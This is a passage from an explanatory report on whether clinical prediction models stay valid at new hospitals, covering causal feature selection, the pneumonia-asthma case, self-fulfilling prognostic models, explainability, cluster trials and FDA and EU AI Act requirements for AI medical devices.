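| Boosted trees | 69.92 | 76.72 | 77.00 |
| Neural network | 69.70 | 73.84 | 73.29 |
| Group DRO | 69.61 | 73.49 | 72.28 |
| IRM | 61.21 | 62.96 | 64.89 |
| REx | 56.62 | 63.53 | 63.06 |

With three of the five methods, the arguably causal features did slightly better than the full set, though the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The two studies' results do not conflict, because Reddy and colleagues averaged over randomly chosen training settings, whereas Nastl and Hardt selected the best model for each set of features. Dropping the features that are clearly not causes may reduce performance very little, but keeping only the certain causes reduces it a lot.

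### What a few labelled cases can add

Most of this work assumes that the developer has no labelled cases from the target setting. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, asked what causal knowledge adds when a few are available. They studied linear models with plenty of training data. Even incomplete causal knowledge narrows the possible sets of features to those that might be invariant, and the labelled cases help to choose between them.

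Their illustration has two causes, X₁ and X₂, and two symptoms, X₃ and X₄. The outcome is the sum of the causes plus noise, and each symptom is the outcome plus noise. In the target setting, both causes and X₃ shift upwards by an amount t, while X₄ keeps its relation to the outcome. The models fitted to the training data then have these mean squared errors:

| Features | Error in the target setting |
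|---|---|
| The two causes | 1 |
| The two causes and the stable symptom | 1/2 |
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 |

The full model is best until t reaches about 1.22. Beyond that, a model using the causes and the stable symptom is best. A model using only the causes is never best, although it does better than the full model once t exceeds about 2.45. Discarding the stable symptom along with the unstable one would double the error without making the model more stable.

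The number of labelled cases a developer needs to choose between two candidate models is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between their errors in the target setting. At t = 3, the errors of the best invariant model and the full model differ by 0.83. At t = 1.5, they differ by only 0.083, so the choice requires about ten times as many cases. Large shifts are therefore the easiest to handle, because it takes fewer cases to identify a bad candidate.

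Kostin and colleagues' procedure fits every candidate on the training data and a local model on half of the labelled target cases. It discards candidates that differ too much from the local model, and returns the local model if none remain. Otherwise, it combines the remaining candidates using the other half of the target cases, drops any that differ too much from the combination, and repeats. Even if the causal knowledge is mistaken, the result should be about as good as local data alone could give.

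If the number of labelled cases falls below a certain constant divided by Δ, every method has a fixed chance of an excess error of at least Δ/8 on some training and target distributions. This is true even with unlimited training data and a list that contains an excellent model, because the developer can't tell which candidate it is. When Δ is small, though, choosing the wrong candidate adds little error. Causal knowledge also doesn't help if the outcome's own mechanism has changed so much that every candidate is poor.

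In simulations of the four-feature example with four or eight labelled cases, causal knowledge made little difference when the shift was small, because the full model was best anyway. It also made little difference when the shift was very large, because even a search through all 16 feature sets found a model about as good as the best invariant one. It helped most at moderate shifts, where a longer list of candidates led to larger errors, especially with only four cases.

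A hospital cannot work out a sample size from these numbers. The theory does not specify its constants, covers only linear models and requires more cases as the number of features grows. Real data also may not provide a useful list of candidate feature sets. In an experiment on ten genes, no set passed the invariance test, so the researchers used all 512 possible sets instead.

### Choosing between the two

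| Situation | Better choice |
|---|---|
| Effects or proxies may lose or reverse their link to the outcome | Causes, plus any effects that are stable |
| No labelled target cases are available, and the worst case matters more than the average | Causes, plus any effects that are stable |
| Effects and proxies change only moderately | All features |
| Important causes are missing from the records or poorly measured | All features |
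| The causes themselves act differently in the new setting | All features, or a model fitted locally |

A developer with data from several sites can fit one model on all the features and another on only those thought to be causal, then compare them by leaving out one site at a time. If the model with all the features is better even at its worst site, the case for dropping features is weak. Dropping them might still help at a new hospital, because the original sites may all share a practice that the new one does not, such as inserting chest tubes before taking the X-ray.

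The buyer of a proprietary model usually cannot refit it, but can ask for a list of its inputs. Inputs that depend on staff decisions, such as the antibiotic orders in Epic's first sepsis model, deserve the most suspicion. The buyer can check whether its own staff make those decisions in the same way and at the same point in a patient's care as staff did where the model was trained.

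## Whether decisions can rest on unexplained correlations

Even if a model stays accurate at a new hospital, decisions based on it may do harm. The risk depends largely on whether the hospital is preparing for an outcome or trying to change it.

In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) use two policymakers to distinguish decisions that need only a prediction from those that depend on a causal effect. One sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella to work, while the other faces a drought and must decide whether to pay for a rain dance. Since an umbrella has no effect on the weather, any correlation that predicts rain well is enough for the first decision. The dance is worth paying for only if it causes rain. Records showing that rain often follows dances would not settle this, since people may dance when clouds are already gathering.

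Let a be the action, Y the outcome and u the payoff. A small change in the action changes the payoff by

du/da = ∂u/∂a + (∂u/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂a).

The first term is the direct value of the action. An umbrella is worth more on a wet day, so this term depends on a prediction of Y. The second term includes the causal effect of the action on the outcome, ∂Y/∂a, which is zero for the umbrella. The rain dance has no value except through the rain it brings, so its first term is zero. Neither term includes the effect of the model's features on the outcome, so someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella doesn't need to know why a falling barometer predicts rain.

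Kleinberg and colleagues applied this to hip and knee replacements under Medicare, the American public insurance for older people. Recovery takes months, so a patient who dies within a year gains little from the operation. They fitted a model to 65,395 patients, using 3,305 inputs from insurance claims, and tested it on 32,695 others. Overall, 4.2% of patients died between one and twelve months after surgery, but 43.5% of the 1% with the highest predicted risk did. (The 43.5% comes from the paper's table. Its text gives 56%, which doesn't fit its statement that this group accounted for 10% of the futile operations.) In a simulation, they gave the operations of the riskiest 10% to eligible patients of median risk. This avoided 10,512 futile operations a year but postponed surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived.

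Nobody has to explain why a particular insurance claim predicts death, but the calculation does require causal knowledge of the operation, which Kleinberg and colleagues took from medical research. They left out deaths in the first month because the surgery might have caused them. They also checked whether the patients with the highest predicted risk had the most to gain from the surgery, but signs of need, such as visits for joint pain, did not vary significantly with that risk.

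An opaque model can also help when the action does change the outcome. Suppose a trial has shown that a drug cuts everyone's risk of a heart attack by a quarter, and doctors consider its side effects as bad as 2 extra percentage points of risk. The drug is worth taking for anyone whose risk without it exceeds 8%. The model can find these patients using whatever predicts heart attacks, because the trial has already measured the drug's effect. But the model must predict the risk without the drug, and it will underestimate that risk if many patients in the training data were already taking the drug.

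### The asthma case

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an American project from the mid-1990s that compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate method that produced readable rules had learned that asthma patients were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

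Asthmatics with pneumonia did have below-average mortality, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and treated them there. They may also notice breathing trouble earlier and seek help sooner. The abstract of a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, presents both explanations as doctors' judgements of what was probably going on. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent asthmatics home without the treatment that had lowered their risk.

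External validation might never have revealed the danger. Suppose 5% of asthmatics with pneumonia die with intensive care and 20% would die at home (invented numbers). The model correctly gives them a 5% risk under usual care. If every other hospital also sends asthmatics to intensive care, 5% die there too, and the model passes each test. If a hospital then treats everyone with a predicted risk below 6% at home, 20% of its asthmatics with pneumonia die. The tests checked the model's estimate of P(death | asthma) under usual care, but the decision depended on P(death | asthma, do(treat at home)). The hospital's decision caused a concept shift that could not have shown up in data from hospitals that gave all asthmatics intensive care.

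Restricting the model to causal features would not have helped either. Asthma was a cause of survival in these data because it led to intensive care.

Whether the model was wrong depends on its intended use. A low score for asthmatics is correct if the hospital wants to find patients who are likely to die despite usual care and give them extra care. The mistake is to treat low risk under usual care as evidence that a patient can do without that care.

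The project's researchers decided against using the neural networks on patients. They assumed the networks had learned the asthma rule too, and they knew ways to correct it, such as retraining without asthmatics. But they could not tell what similar patterns the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually aggressive treatment. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowered risk, because they could change the weight on asthma.

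A hospital with an opaque model can run a cruder check by looking up what care the patients rated as low-risk received. If many of them received intensive care, their survival is no evidence that they would have been safe at home.

### Self-fulfilling predictions

Sending asthmatics home would at least have made the model look worse, because patients with low scores would have started dying. In other cases, the harm makes the model look better. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) works out when this happens.

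In an invented example, a hospital treats two groups of patients of equal size. With treatment, 30% of the first group and 20% of the second die. The treatment is unpleasant, so the hospital decides to reserve it for patients with a good prognosis. A model correctly predicts a higher risk of death for the first group, and the hospital stops treating that group.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
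| Mortality, first group | 30% | 50% |
| Mortality, second group | 20% | 20% |
| Mortality, all patients | 25% | 35% |
| AUROC | 0.57 | 0.66 |

With only two possible scores, the AUROC is

½ + ½ × (first group's share of deaths − first group's share of survivors).

After the change, the first group's share of the deaths rose from 60% to 71%, and its share of the survivors fell from 47% to 38%. The model separates the dead from the survivors better because the hospital has stopped treating the patients predicted to die.

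Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hypothetical cancer centre that reserves radiotherapy for patients with a long predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a shorter predicted survival, but their tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre withholds treatment from the patients it would help most. Doctors already use scores in a similar way. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, for example, is meant to spare patients with a poor prognosis from futile treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how a hospital might deny ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, to anyone with a predicted survival below 10%. If that rule excluded patients who had received stem-cell transplants, the hospital would never find out that better machines had improved their chances.

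The proofs cover a simple setting in which the model uses one feature with two values, doctors previously treated either everyone or nobody, and they now treat only patients on one side of a threshold. In that setting, a change in AUROC after deployment has a definite meaning, which depends on the earlier treatment policy.

| Patients treated under the new rule | Earlier policy | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
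|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good prognosis | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Those with a good prognosis | Treat nobody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those at high risk | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those at high risk | Treat nobody | Harmful | Beneficial |

Simulations with ordinary treatment effects also produced harmful policies that raised the AUROC, sometimes by more than 0.1. Van Amsterdam and colleagues intend the table for checking whether a model already in use has done harm, and do not recommend it for evaluating new ones.

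A policy that reduces deaths can lower the model's AUROC. Suppose instead that nobody was receiving treatment and that 30% and 20% of the two groups were dying. A hospital then uses the model to treat the first group, whose mortality falls to 22%. Overall mortality falls from 25% to 21%, but the AUROC drops from 0.57 to 0.52. A hospital that judged the model by its AUROC might withdraw it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this could explain some disappointing results for models in use, such as those for Epic's first sepsis model, though they do not show that it does in Epic's case.

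Checking calibration reveals the change in both examples, but not whether the change is good. The model still gives the first group a 30% risk of death, while 50% die in one example and 22% in the other. Suppose a model was calibrated on past patients and a hospital then uses it to decide whom to treat. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the model stays calibrated only if, for each type of patient, either the treatment has not changed or it makes no difference to the outcome. A model that is perfectly calibrated before and after deployment has therefore changed no outcomes, and is useless for deciding on treatment.

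This complicates the advice to keep validating a model locally. If the hospital in the first example recalibrates the model, the model will correctly predict that half of the untreated group will die. Its accuracy may then seem to justify withholding the treatment. To notice the harm, the hospital has to track who receives treatment and how many patients die, as well as the model's errors.

Acting on a prediction can keep doctors from learning whether it was right, even when the outcome would have been the same anyway. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If doctors withdraw life support because a model predicts death, the patient's death counts as a correct prediction, whether or not the patient could have lived. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight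 to such outcomes when developers retrain a model. That works only if some patients predicted to die still receive treatment, since reweighting cannot replace missing cases. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) mentions setting aside a group of patients for whom doctors do not follow the model's recommendation, which is one way to keep such cases in the data.

Even a perfectly calibrated prediction can mislead a doctor about the treatment itself. *2-Step Agent* (2026) gives an artificial example in which the outcome is a patient's initial health plus the treatment effect times the dose, measured relative to some standard. A patient has an initial health of 1, past patients received an average dose of 1, and the true effect is 1, so the model correctly predicts 2. A doctor who wrongly believes that the average dose was −1 has to explain the same prediction by

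2 = 1 + effect × (−1),

and concludes that the treatment does harm. The doctor withholds it, and the patient's expected outcome is one unit worse than it would have been without the model. Telling the doctor the true average dose corrects the error. A supplier can disclose how past patients were treated without revealing anything about the model's internal rule.

### Whether an explanation would help

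Some philosophers and doctors argue that a model's tested accuracy can be enough reason to use it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still do not know why lithium stabilises mood. Relying on plausible explanations has also done harm. Researchers once expected high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but a trial found more cancers and more deaths among those who took them. On this view, hospitals should use an opaque model only for the tasks on which testers have confirmed its accuracy. Supporters add that more patients would die if hospitals chose a less accurate model because people can understand how it works.

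In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, the economists Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) estimated the social return on acting on algorithms' predictions in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education. In each case, they found large benefits at no net cost to the government. They call for more work on developing and carefully evaluating these programmes, but do not conclude that governments should necessarily expand them.

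In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) say they think complex models are more like X-ray machines than drugs. Hospitals let only specialists operate X-ray machines, because an operator must understand how the machine can fail. They also argue that hospitals need not choose between explanation and testing, since they can demand both. Trials are slow and expensive, so developers save money if an explanation exposes an implausible model before a trial begins.

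The comparison with drugs is also weak because a high AUROC on past records doesn't show what happens when doctors act on the predictions. Doctors trust aspirin because they know what happens when patients take it, so the comparison is an argument for testing model-based decisions in trials.

Much of the dispute concerns post-hoc explanations, which describe the behaviour of an opaque model after training. SHAP values, which the online shop used, are one example. Marzyeh Ghassemi and others doubt that such explanations help with individual patients. Suppose a program highlights the kidney in a scan as the reason for a prediction. The doctor sees a kidney and is reassured, but the model may have responded to something else in the same area. Cinà and colleagues accept this objection for images but not for tabular records. If an explanation includes a patient's glucose level, a doctor can at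 least judge whether glucose is relevant.

That reply is only partly convincing, because the explanation may misdescribe the model. Cinà and colleagues themselves report that different methods can give inconsistent explanations and that people more readily believe explanations that confirm their views. The two sides disagree less about using explanations across many patients. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using them to audit and monitor systems. An audit showing that asthma lowered the predicted risk across thousands of patients would have been a useful warning, even if the explanations for some individuals were wrong.

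The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should build readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Results from the pneumonia data support her. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues fitted a readable model to records of 14,199 patients. The model adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features. Its AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.849 for the best opaque method they tested. The curves showed the asthma pattern again, and similar patterns for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the researchers suspect have the same cause.

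One curve also revealed that the database recorded normal heart rates as zero. This was the value for 91% of patients, and the database contained no rates between 40 and 120. If another hospital entered the actual rates, the model would receive values that were absent from its training data.

Readable models have limits too. The argument for them is strongest for tables, because an X-ray has no columns to plot. Even with a table, someone has to recognise a suspicious pattern and know its cause. The curve for asthma does not show the effect of intensive care, and a reader without medical knowledge might take it as evidence that asthma protects the lungs. Caruana and colleagues say they would need to investigate further before editing the terms for lung disease and chest pain.

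Others want causal grounding, which is evidence of why a feature is linked to the outcome, so that they can tell when the link would break. Wan, Caffo and Vedula (2022), in *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models*, assume that a disease process causally connects a clinical model's inputs to its outcome, and they regard external validation as a way to rule out spurious associations. The best argument for causal grounding is that it can cover conditions without data, such as an untried policy. For example, anyone who knew why asthmatics survived could have predicted what would happen if hospitals sent them home.

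But requiring a causal account of every feature would exclude useful models, including the joint-replacement model. Features that experts class as causal often predict less accurately in new settings than the full set of features does. The requirement could also give false confidence, as the vitamin trial shows. The asthma case calls only for knowing how the decision will change patients' care and how that change will affect them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) similarly argues that developers should treat a predictive model as part of a policy and evaluate its effects on decisions and outcomes.

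### Randomised trials of the decision rule

A hospital can measure those effects without knowing any mechanism. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which researchers randomly give some doctors or other caregivers access to the model and then compare average patient outcomes between the two groups. Randomising doctors instead of patients means that a doctor does not have to forget what the model has taught them when treating the next patient. A before-and-after comparison would be weaker, because other policies may change at the same time.

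In the first invented example, the trial would find 35% mortality with the model and 25% without it, whatever happened to the AUROC. If researchers randomised individual patients, they would need about 325 in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% level. A cluster trial needs more, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes. With 50 patients per doctor and a correlation of 0.02 between their outcomes, the number grows by a factor of

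1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98,

to about 644 patients, or 13 doctors, in each arm. Detecting an improvement from 25% to 23% would take about 283 doctors in each arm. Most hospitals could not run such a trial alone.

Caruana and colleagues point out that randomising patients' care to obtain unbiased data is usually unethical. For example, a hospital should not send asthmatics home at random to measure how many die. A trial that randomises access to a model is easier to justify when doctors can overrule the model and nobody knows whether it helps. Researchers should still look for foreseeable harms before the trial, for instance by checking what care the patients rated low-risk by the model received.

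A trial's result may also not hold for a different population. Suppose a rule lowers mortality by 2 percentage points among younger patients and raises it by 4 among older ones (invented numbers). In a trial where 20% of patients are older, the rule lowers overall mortality by 0.8 points, but at a hospital where half are older, it raises mortality by 1 point. If the researchers report the effects by age, the hospital can reweight them for its own patients, as in the earlier treatment example. Other things the rule may depend on are harder to adjust for, such as whether intensive care has a free bed or whether doctors trust the model enough to follow it. Cinà and colleagues add that trial populations are often unrepresentative and trials quickly go out of date.

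Knowing how the rule saves lives helps a hospital judge whether it will see the same benefit. If the rule works by getting patients into intensive care sooner, a hospital without spare beds has reason to doubt that it will. When the mechanism is unknown, researchers can repeat the trial at varied hospitals and calculate a prediction interval for the effect at a new one, as testers do for the AUROC.

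Suppliers also update their models faster than anyone can run trials. In *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) propose using an old trial to set limits on the effect of a new model. They assume that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one. They also assume that doctors rely more on models that perform better, and that this greater reliance improves outcomes when the prediction is right and worsens them when it is wrong.

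In a simplified invented example, doctors trust the old and new models equally. The two models agree on 90% of the patients in the old trial, 92% of whom survived. The new model corrects the old one's errors on 7% of patients, 80% of whom survived, and makes new errors on the remaining 3%, 90% of whom survived. Survival with the old model was therefore 91.1%. For the corrected cases, survival with the new model should be at least 80%, but it could be as high as 100%. For the new errors, it should be at most 90%, but it could be as low as zero. The limits on overall survival are

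0.9 × 92% + 0.07 × 80% + 0.03 × 0% = 88.4% and

0.9 × 92% + 0.07 × 100% + 0.03 × 90% = 92.5%.

The new model makes fewer errors, but the old trial cannot establish that it would save more lives.

Researchers can partly check the assumptions if the old trial compared several models. For example, if patients did better with a wrong prediction than with a correct one, the first assumption is false, but passing this check doesn't prove it true. The method works best for diagnosis, where someone can establish the correct answer afterwards and the prediction doesn't alter it. This excludes many predictions of death or recovery, because treatment changes those outcomes. Zhang and colleagues have demonstrated the method only in a partly simulated study, and its limits apply to patients like those in the original trial.

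## What medical device regulators require

Few hospitals can run a trial before buying a model, so many rely on a regulator's review. In the United States, the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI by July 2025, up from 950 in August 2024 (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). The manufacturer must support its claim that the device is safe and effective for a stated use, but it does not have to explain why the model's predictions are right.

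### Which software the FDA reviews

Some software that supports doctors' decisions is exempt from FDA review under American law. Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products* (2026) explains that the FDA considers whether the doctor can understand the basis of a recommendation, whatever method produced it. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify for the exemption. An opaque model that reads X-rays therefore needs review, while a readable score based on age and a few vital signs might reach hospitals without it.

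In January 2026 the FDA widened the exemption. According to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026), the agency's guidance no longer discusses the urgency of the decision or the degree of automation, both of which could previously count against a program. The FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. A doctor who can follow a score still can't tell from that whether it works in another hospital, as the linear models of eye pressure showed.

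Software that does need review can take one of three main routes:

- In a 510(k) notification, the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.
- In a De Novo request, the FDA classifies a new type of device that has no such predecessor.
- Premarket approval (PMA) is the most demanding route, for the devices with the highest risk.

A device that uses AI can be substantially equivalent to one that does not if it has the same intended use and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. In a De Novo decision, the FDA can set special controls, which are legal requirements for every later device of that type. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) lists two recent orders of this kind. One covers software that analyses images from a swallowed camera, and its controls address false positives and algorithm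 failures. The FDA classified this software in December 2023 but took almost three years to publish the order.

### What a submission should contain

The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) gives the fullest account of the evidence regulators expect. Under it, a manufacturer states who will use the device, in what setting, at what point in a patient's care, and with which scanners or other sources of input. This statement is similar to the definition of a target population in medicine, but it also lists the permitted machines. The manufacturer also sets the criteria for success before running its main study.

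The FDA wants test data that the developers have never had access to, generally from different hospitals than the training data. It asks the manufacturer to explain why these data are "a robust external validation". It considers a single test site generally inadequate and suggests that at least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate.

Testing at three sites can reveal a gross failure, but it provides little evidence of how the model will perform at a fourth. In the earlier invented example, five sites gave a prediction interval of about 0.66 to 0.90 for the AUROC at a new hospital. With three sites, it would be 0.58 to 0.98.

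The FDA warns that AI devices may be more sensitive than traditional devices to peculiarities of the training or test data, and so may need a higher proportion of American patients in their tests. It advises manufacturers that use foreign data to compare the patients, disease prevalence and medical practice with those in the United States.

Manufacturers should break down results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, site and equipment, with a confidence interval for every estimate. A subgroup needs enough patients for a statistically conclusive result only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about it. Otherwise, the FDA asks only for "reasonable numbers". A subgroup analysis can therefore meet this standard but include too few patients to detect a serious loss of accuracy.

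Under the draft, manufacturers should also stress-test the model by assessing how it responds to reasonably foreseeable changes in its inputs and conditions of use, to the extent that the risk justifies it. They should report any differences between the version they tested and the version they will sell. The experiments with the kidney network showed that even a change of random seed can matter.

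For devices that help doctors read images, the main evidence is usually a reader study, which compares doctors' performance with and without the device. A reader study is closer to actual use than the model's AUROC alone, but better reading does not necessarily improve patients' outcomes. The FDA accepts several kinds of evidence depending on the device, from laboratory tests to studies of patient outcomes, and does not require a randomised trial for every device.

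### Opacity and shortcuts in the FDA's review

In the draft, the FDA acknowledges that many models are opaque and rely on correlations "that may not map directly to biologically plausible mechanisms of action". In response, it asks manufacturers for more representative data, subgroup results and clear information for users, but does not require a causal account of each feature for authorisation.

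The FDA asks for a technical description detailed enough for a competent specialist to build an equivalent model, including the architecture, inputs, training method and parameters. It therefore knows more about a proprietary model than the hospital that buys it does. But a reviewer who has every parameter of a large neural network still can't tell from them why the network made a particular prediction.

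The draft's examples of shortcuts include a ruler that doctors placed beside melanomas in photographs. The FDA warns that a shortcut is particularly hard to find if the test data share it. Testing at different sites is a good defence against a mark that only one hospital uses, but not against a common practice such as inserting chest tubes.

Submissions have often contained less than the draft recommends. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), Wu, Wu and colleagues examined the public summaries for 130 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2015 and 2020. Of these devices, 126 had only retrospective studies, which used data collected before the evaluation, and the summaries for 93 reported no test at more than one site. Some manufacturers may have run such tests without mentioning them in the summary, and the figures predate the current draft. But the FDA wrote in its *Request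 For Public Comment* (September 2025) that many AI devices are still evaluated mainly through retrospective tests or fixed benchmarks.

### Which documents are binding

Manufacturers must follow statutes, regulations, special controls and conditions of approval. FDA guidance is not binding, so they can use another approach if it satisfies the law. A manufacturer can also take on binding requirements through a predetermined change control plan, which lets it update a device without a new submission each time.

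Congress gave predetermined change control plans a legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA issued its final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024. The current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the National Law Review dates to 18 August 2025. A plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Test data should generally come from several sites that did not supply the training data.

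The guidance is voluntary, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a manufacturer departs from the plan, such as by releasing an update that missed the performance criteria, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seek an injunction or seize it. To guard against gradual decline, another manufacturer claiming equivalence to an updated device must compare its own product with the version that the FDA authorised before any updates under the plan.

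The January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is still not in force, and the FDA's page for it is marked "Not for implementation". *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions* (McCarty, 2025) reports that two major trade associations considered the draft partly redundant. For fiscal 2026, the FDA put the final version on its B-list of documents to publish if resources permit (*CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*). *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising it is now a top priority for fiscal 2027, along with drafting guidance on generative AI.

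### Monitoring after authorisation

Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, but these reports are unlikely to reveal a gradual loss of accuracy. If a model starts to miss more pneumonias, each miss may look like an ordinary delay in a busy department. The FDA says in its 2025 draft that users may be less likely to notice a change if the device is highly automated, or if it makes a prognosis that a different doctor later follows up.

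In the draft, the FDA recommends monitoring plans that cover changes in patients, inputs, data quality and users' behaviour. But whether a submission must include such a plan depends on the route:

- For a 510(k), the FDA generally does not require one unless it is a special control for that type of device.
- For a De Novo request, the FDA may make monitoring a special control.
- For premarket approval, it may make monitoring a condition.

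This area is unsettled. In September 2025, the FDA requested comment on which metrics and data sources people use, what triggers a closer investigation and how they respond when performance falls. It was particularly interested in methods already deployed at scale. The request set no policy, and the comment period closed on 1 December 2025.

FDA scientists have worked on the shift tests and OOD detection that such monitoring would need. Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, combined a score for individual images with control charts, which factories use to notice when a process has drifted. Their system caught about 98% of images of the wrong type, such as other radiographs mixed in with chest X-rays, and about 85% of children's chest X-rays when adults' were the norm. As in the intensive-care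 records, the gross difference was easier to detect than the subtle one. The experiments did not test whether a diagnostic model would have got the unfamiliar images wrong.

### Generative devices

The conditions of use are harder to state and test for generative AI, which produces text or other content, because a user can type almost anything and similar questions can produce different answers. On 18 August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises the FDA's proposals.

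The FDA would judge a device's risk by how much it does on its own and the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Because nobody can test every possible input, the agency is considering an assessment modelled on the training of doctors. A device would first undergo benchmark tests of its knowledge, safety and communication. The manufacturer would then confirm its performance under clinical conditions. Depending on the risk, the methods could range from tests on past patient data or silent use in a hospital to a randomised trial.

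The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before authorisation in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This protects patients only if the monitoring can detect harm and someone acts on the result. Many generative devices also rely on another company's model. If that company changes the model, the device may behave differently even though its manufacturer has changed nothing.

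None of this is policy yet. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the FDA's paper sets no regulatory expectations. Comments were due by 19 October 2026.

### The European Union's AI Act

In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in their surroundings. If a system keeps learning after release, its developers must limit the risk that its biased outputs distort what it learns next.

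Article 15 doesn't specify a minimum accuracy or number of test sites. Article 10 is more relevant to whether a model will work in a new hospital, since it requires providers to choose data with the system's intended geographical and functional setting in mind. A manufacturer could comply by running a well-chosen external validation, but much depends on what assessors accept as "appropriate".

A law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these EU duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date applies to AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Those safety laws continue to apply in the meantime.

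### Tools for reporting and appraising studies

Doctors and hospitals reading a validation study can use TRIPOD+AI (2024), a checklist with no legal force that covers what researchers should report about a prediction model. Researchers should report where and when they collected the data, and how the test data differ from the training data in setting, patients, inputs and outcome. They should also give performance with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups. A study can follow every item on the checklist and still report a weak test, such as a random split of one hospital's data.

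PROBAST+AI (2025) helps readers judge the study itself. It has separate questions for how researchers developed a model and how they evaluated it, covering the patients and data sources, the inputs, the outcome and the analysis. It also separates risk of bias from applicability, which is how well the study matches the reader's question. A careful study at three university hospitals could have a low risk of bias and still be a poor guide for a rural clinic. In its 2025 draft, the FDA cites the original PROBAST when warning against letting training data leak into the test.

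### An invented device's file

A hypothetical manufacturer wants to sell the model from the earlier example, which moves likely pneumonias to the front of the radiologist's queue. An older program with the same intended use is already on the market, so the manufacturer uses the 510(k) pathway and follows the 2025 draft.

| Part of the file | What the manufacturer submits | Evidence of OOD validity |
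|---|---|---|
| Device description | Adults in emergency departments, three makes of X-ray machine, a radiologist who still reads every image | None, but it fixes the conditions that the tests must cover |
| Data management | Training images from four hospitals, test images from three others | Shows that the test sites are new to the model |
| Model description | Architecture, training method and checks on input quality | Describes an OOD gate, if the manufacturer has built one |
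| Validation | Results overall and by site, machine and patient group | The main evidence |
| Labelling | Test sites, sample sizes, results and known limitations | Lets a hospital compare its own patients and machines |
| Monitoring plan | Usually optional on this route | Missing unless the manufacturer volunteers it |
| Change control plan | Retraining for a fourth make of machine | A new test on images from that machine |

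The manufacturer decides in advance that the model passes if the 95% confidence interval for its overall sensitivity lies above 75%. The test includes 150 patients with pneumonia from each of three hospitals (all numbers here are invented). The model detects pneumonia in 132 patients at the first hospital, 126 at the second and 108 at the third. Its overall sensitivity is 366/450 = 81%, with an interval of about 78% to 85%, so it passes.

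At the third hospital, however, its sensitivity is only 72%, with an interval of about 65% to 79%. The group of hospitals in the earlier example required 80% at each site, so it would have rejected this model. A buyer who sees only the overall figure would not know that sensitivity is this low at one site.

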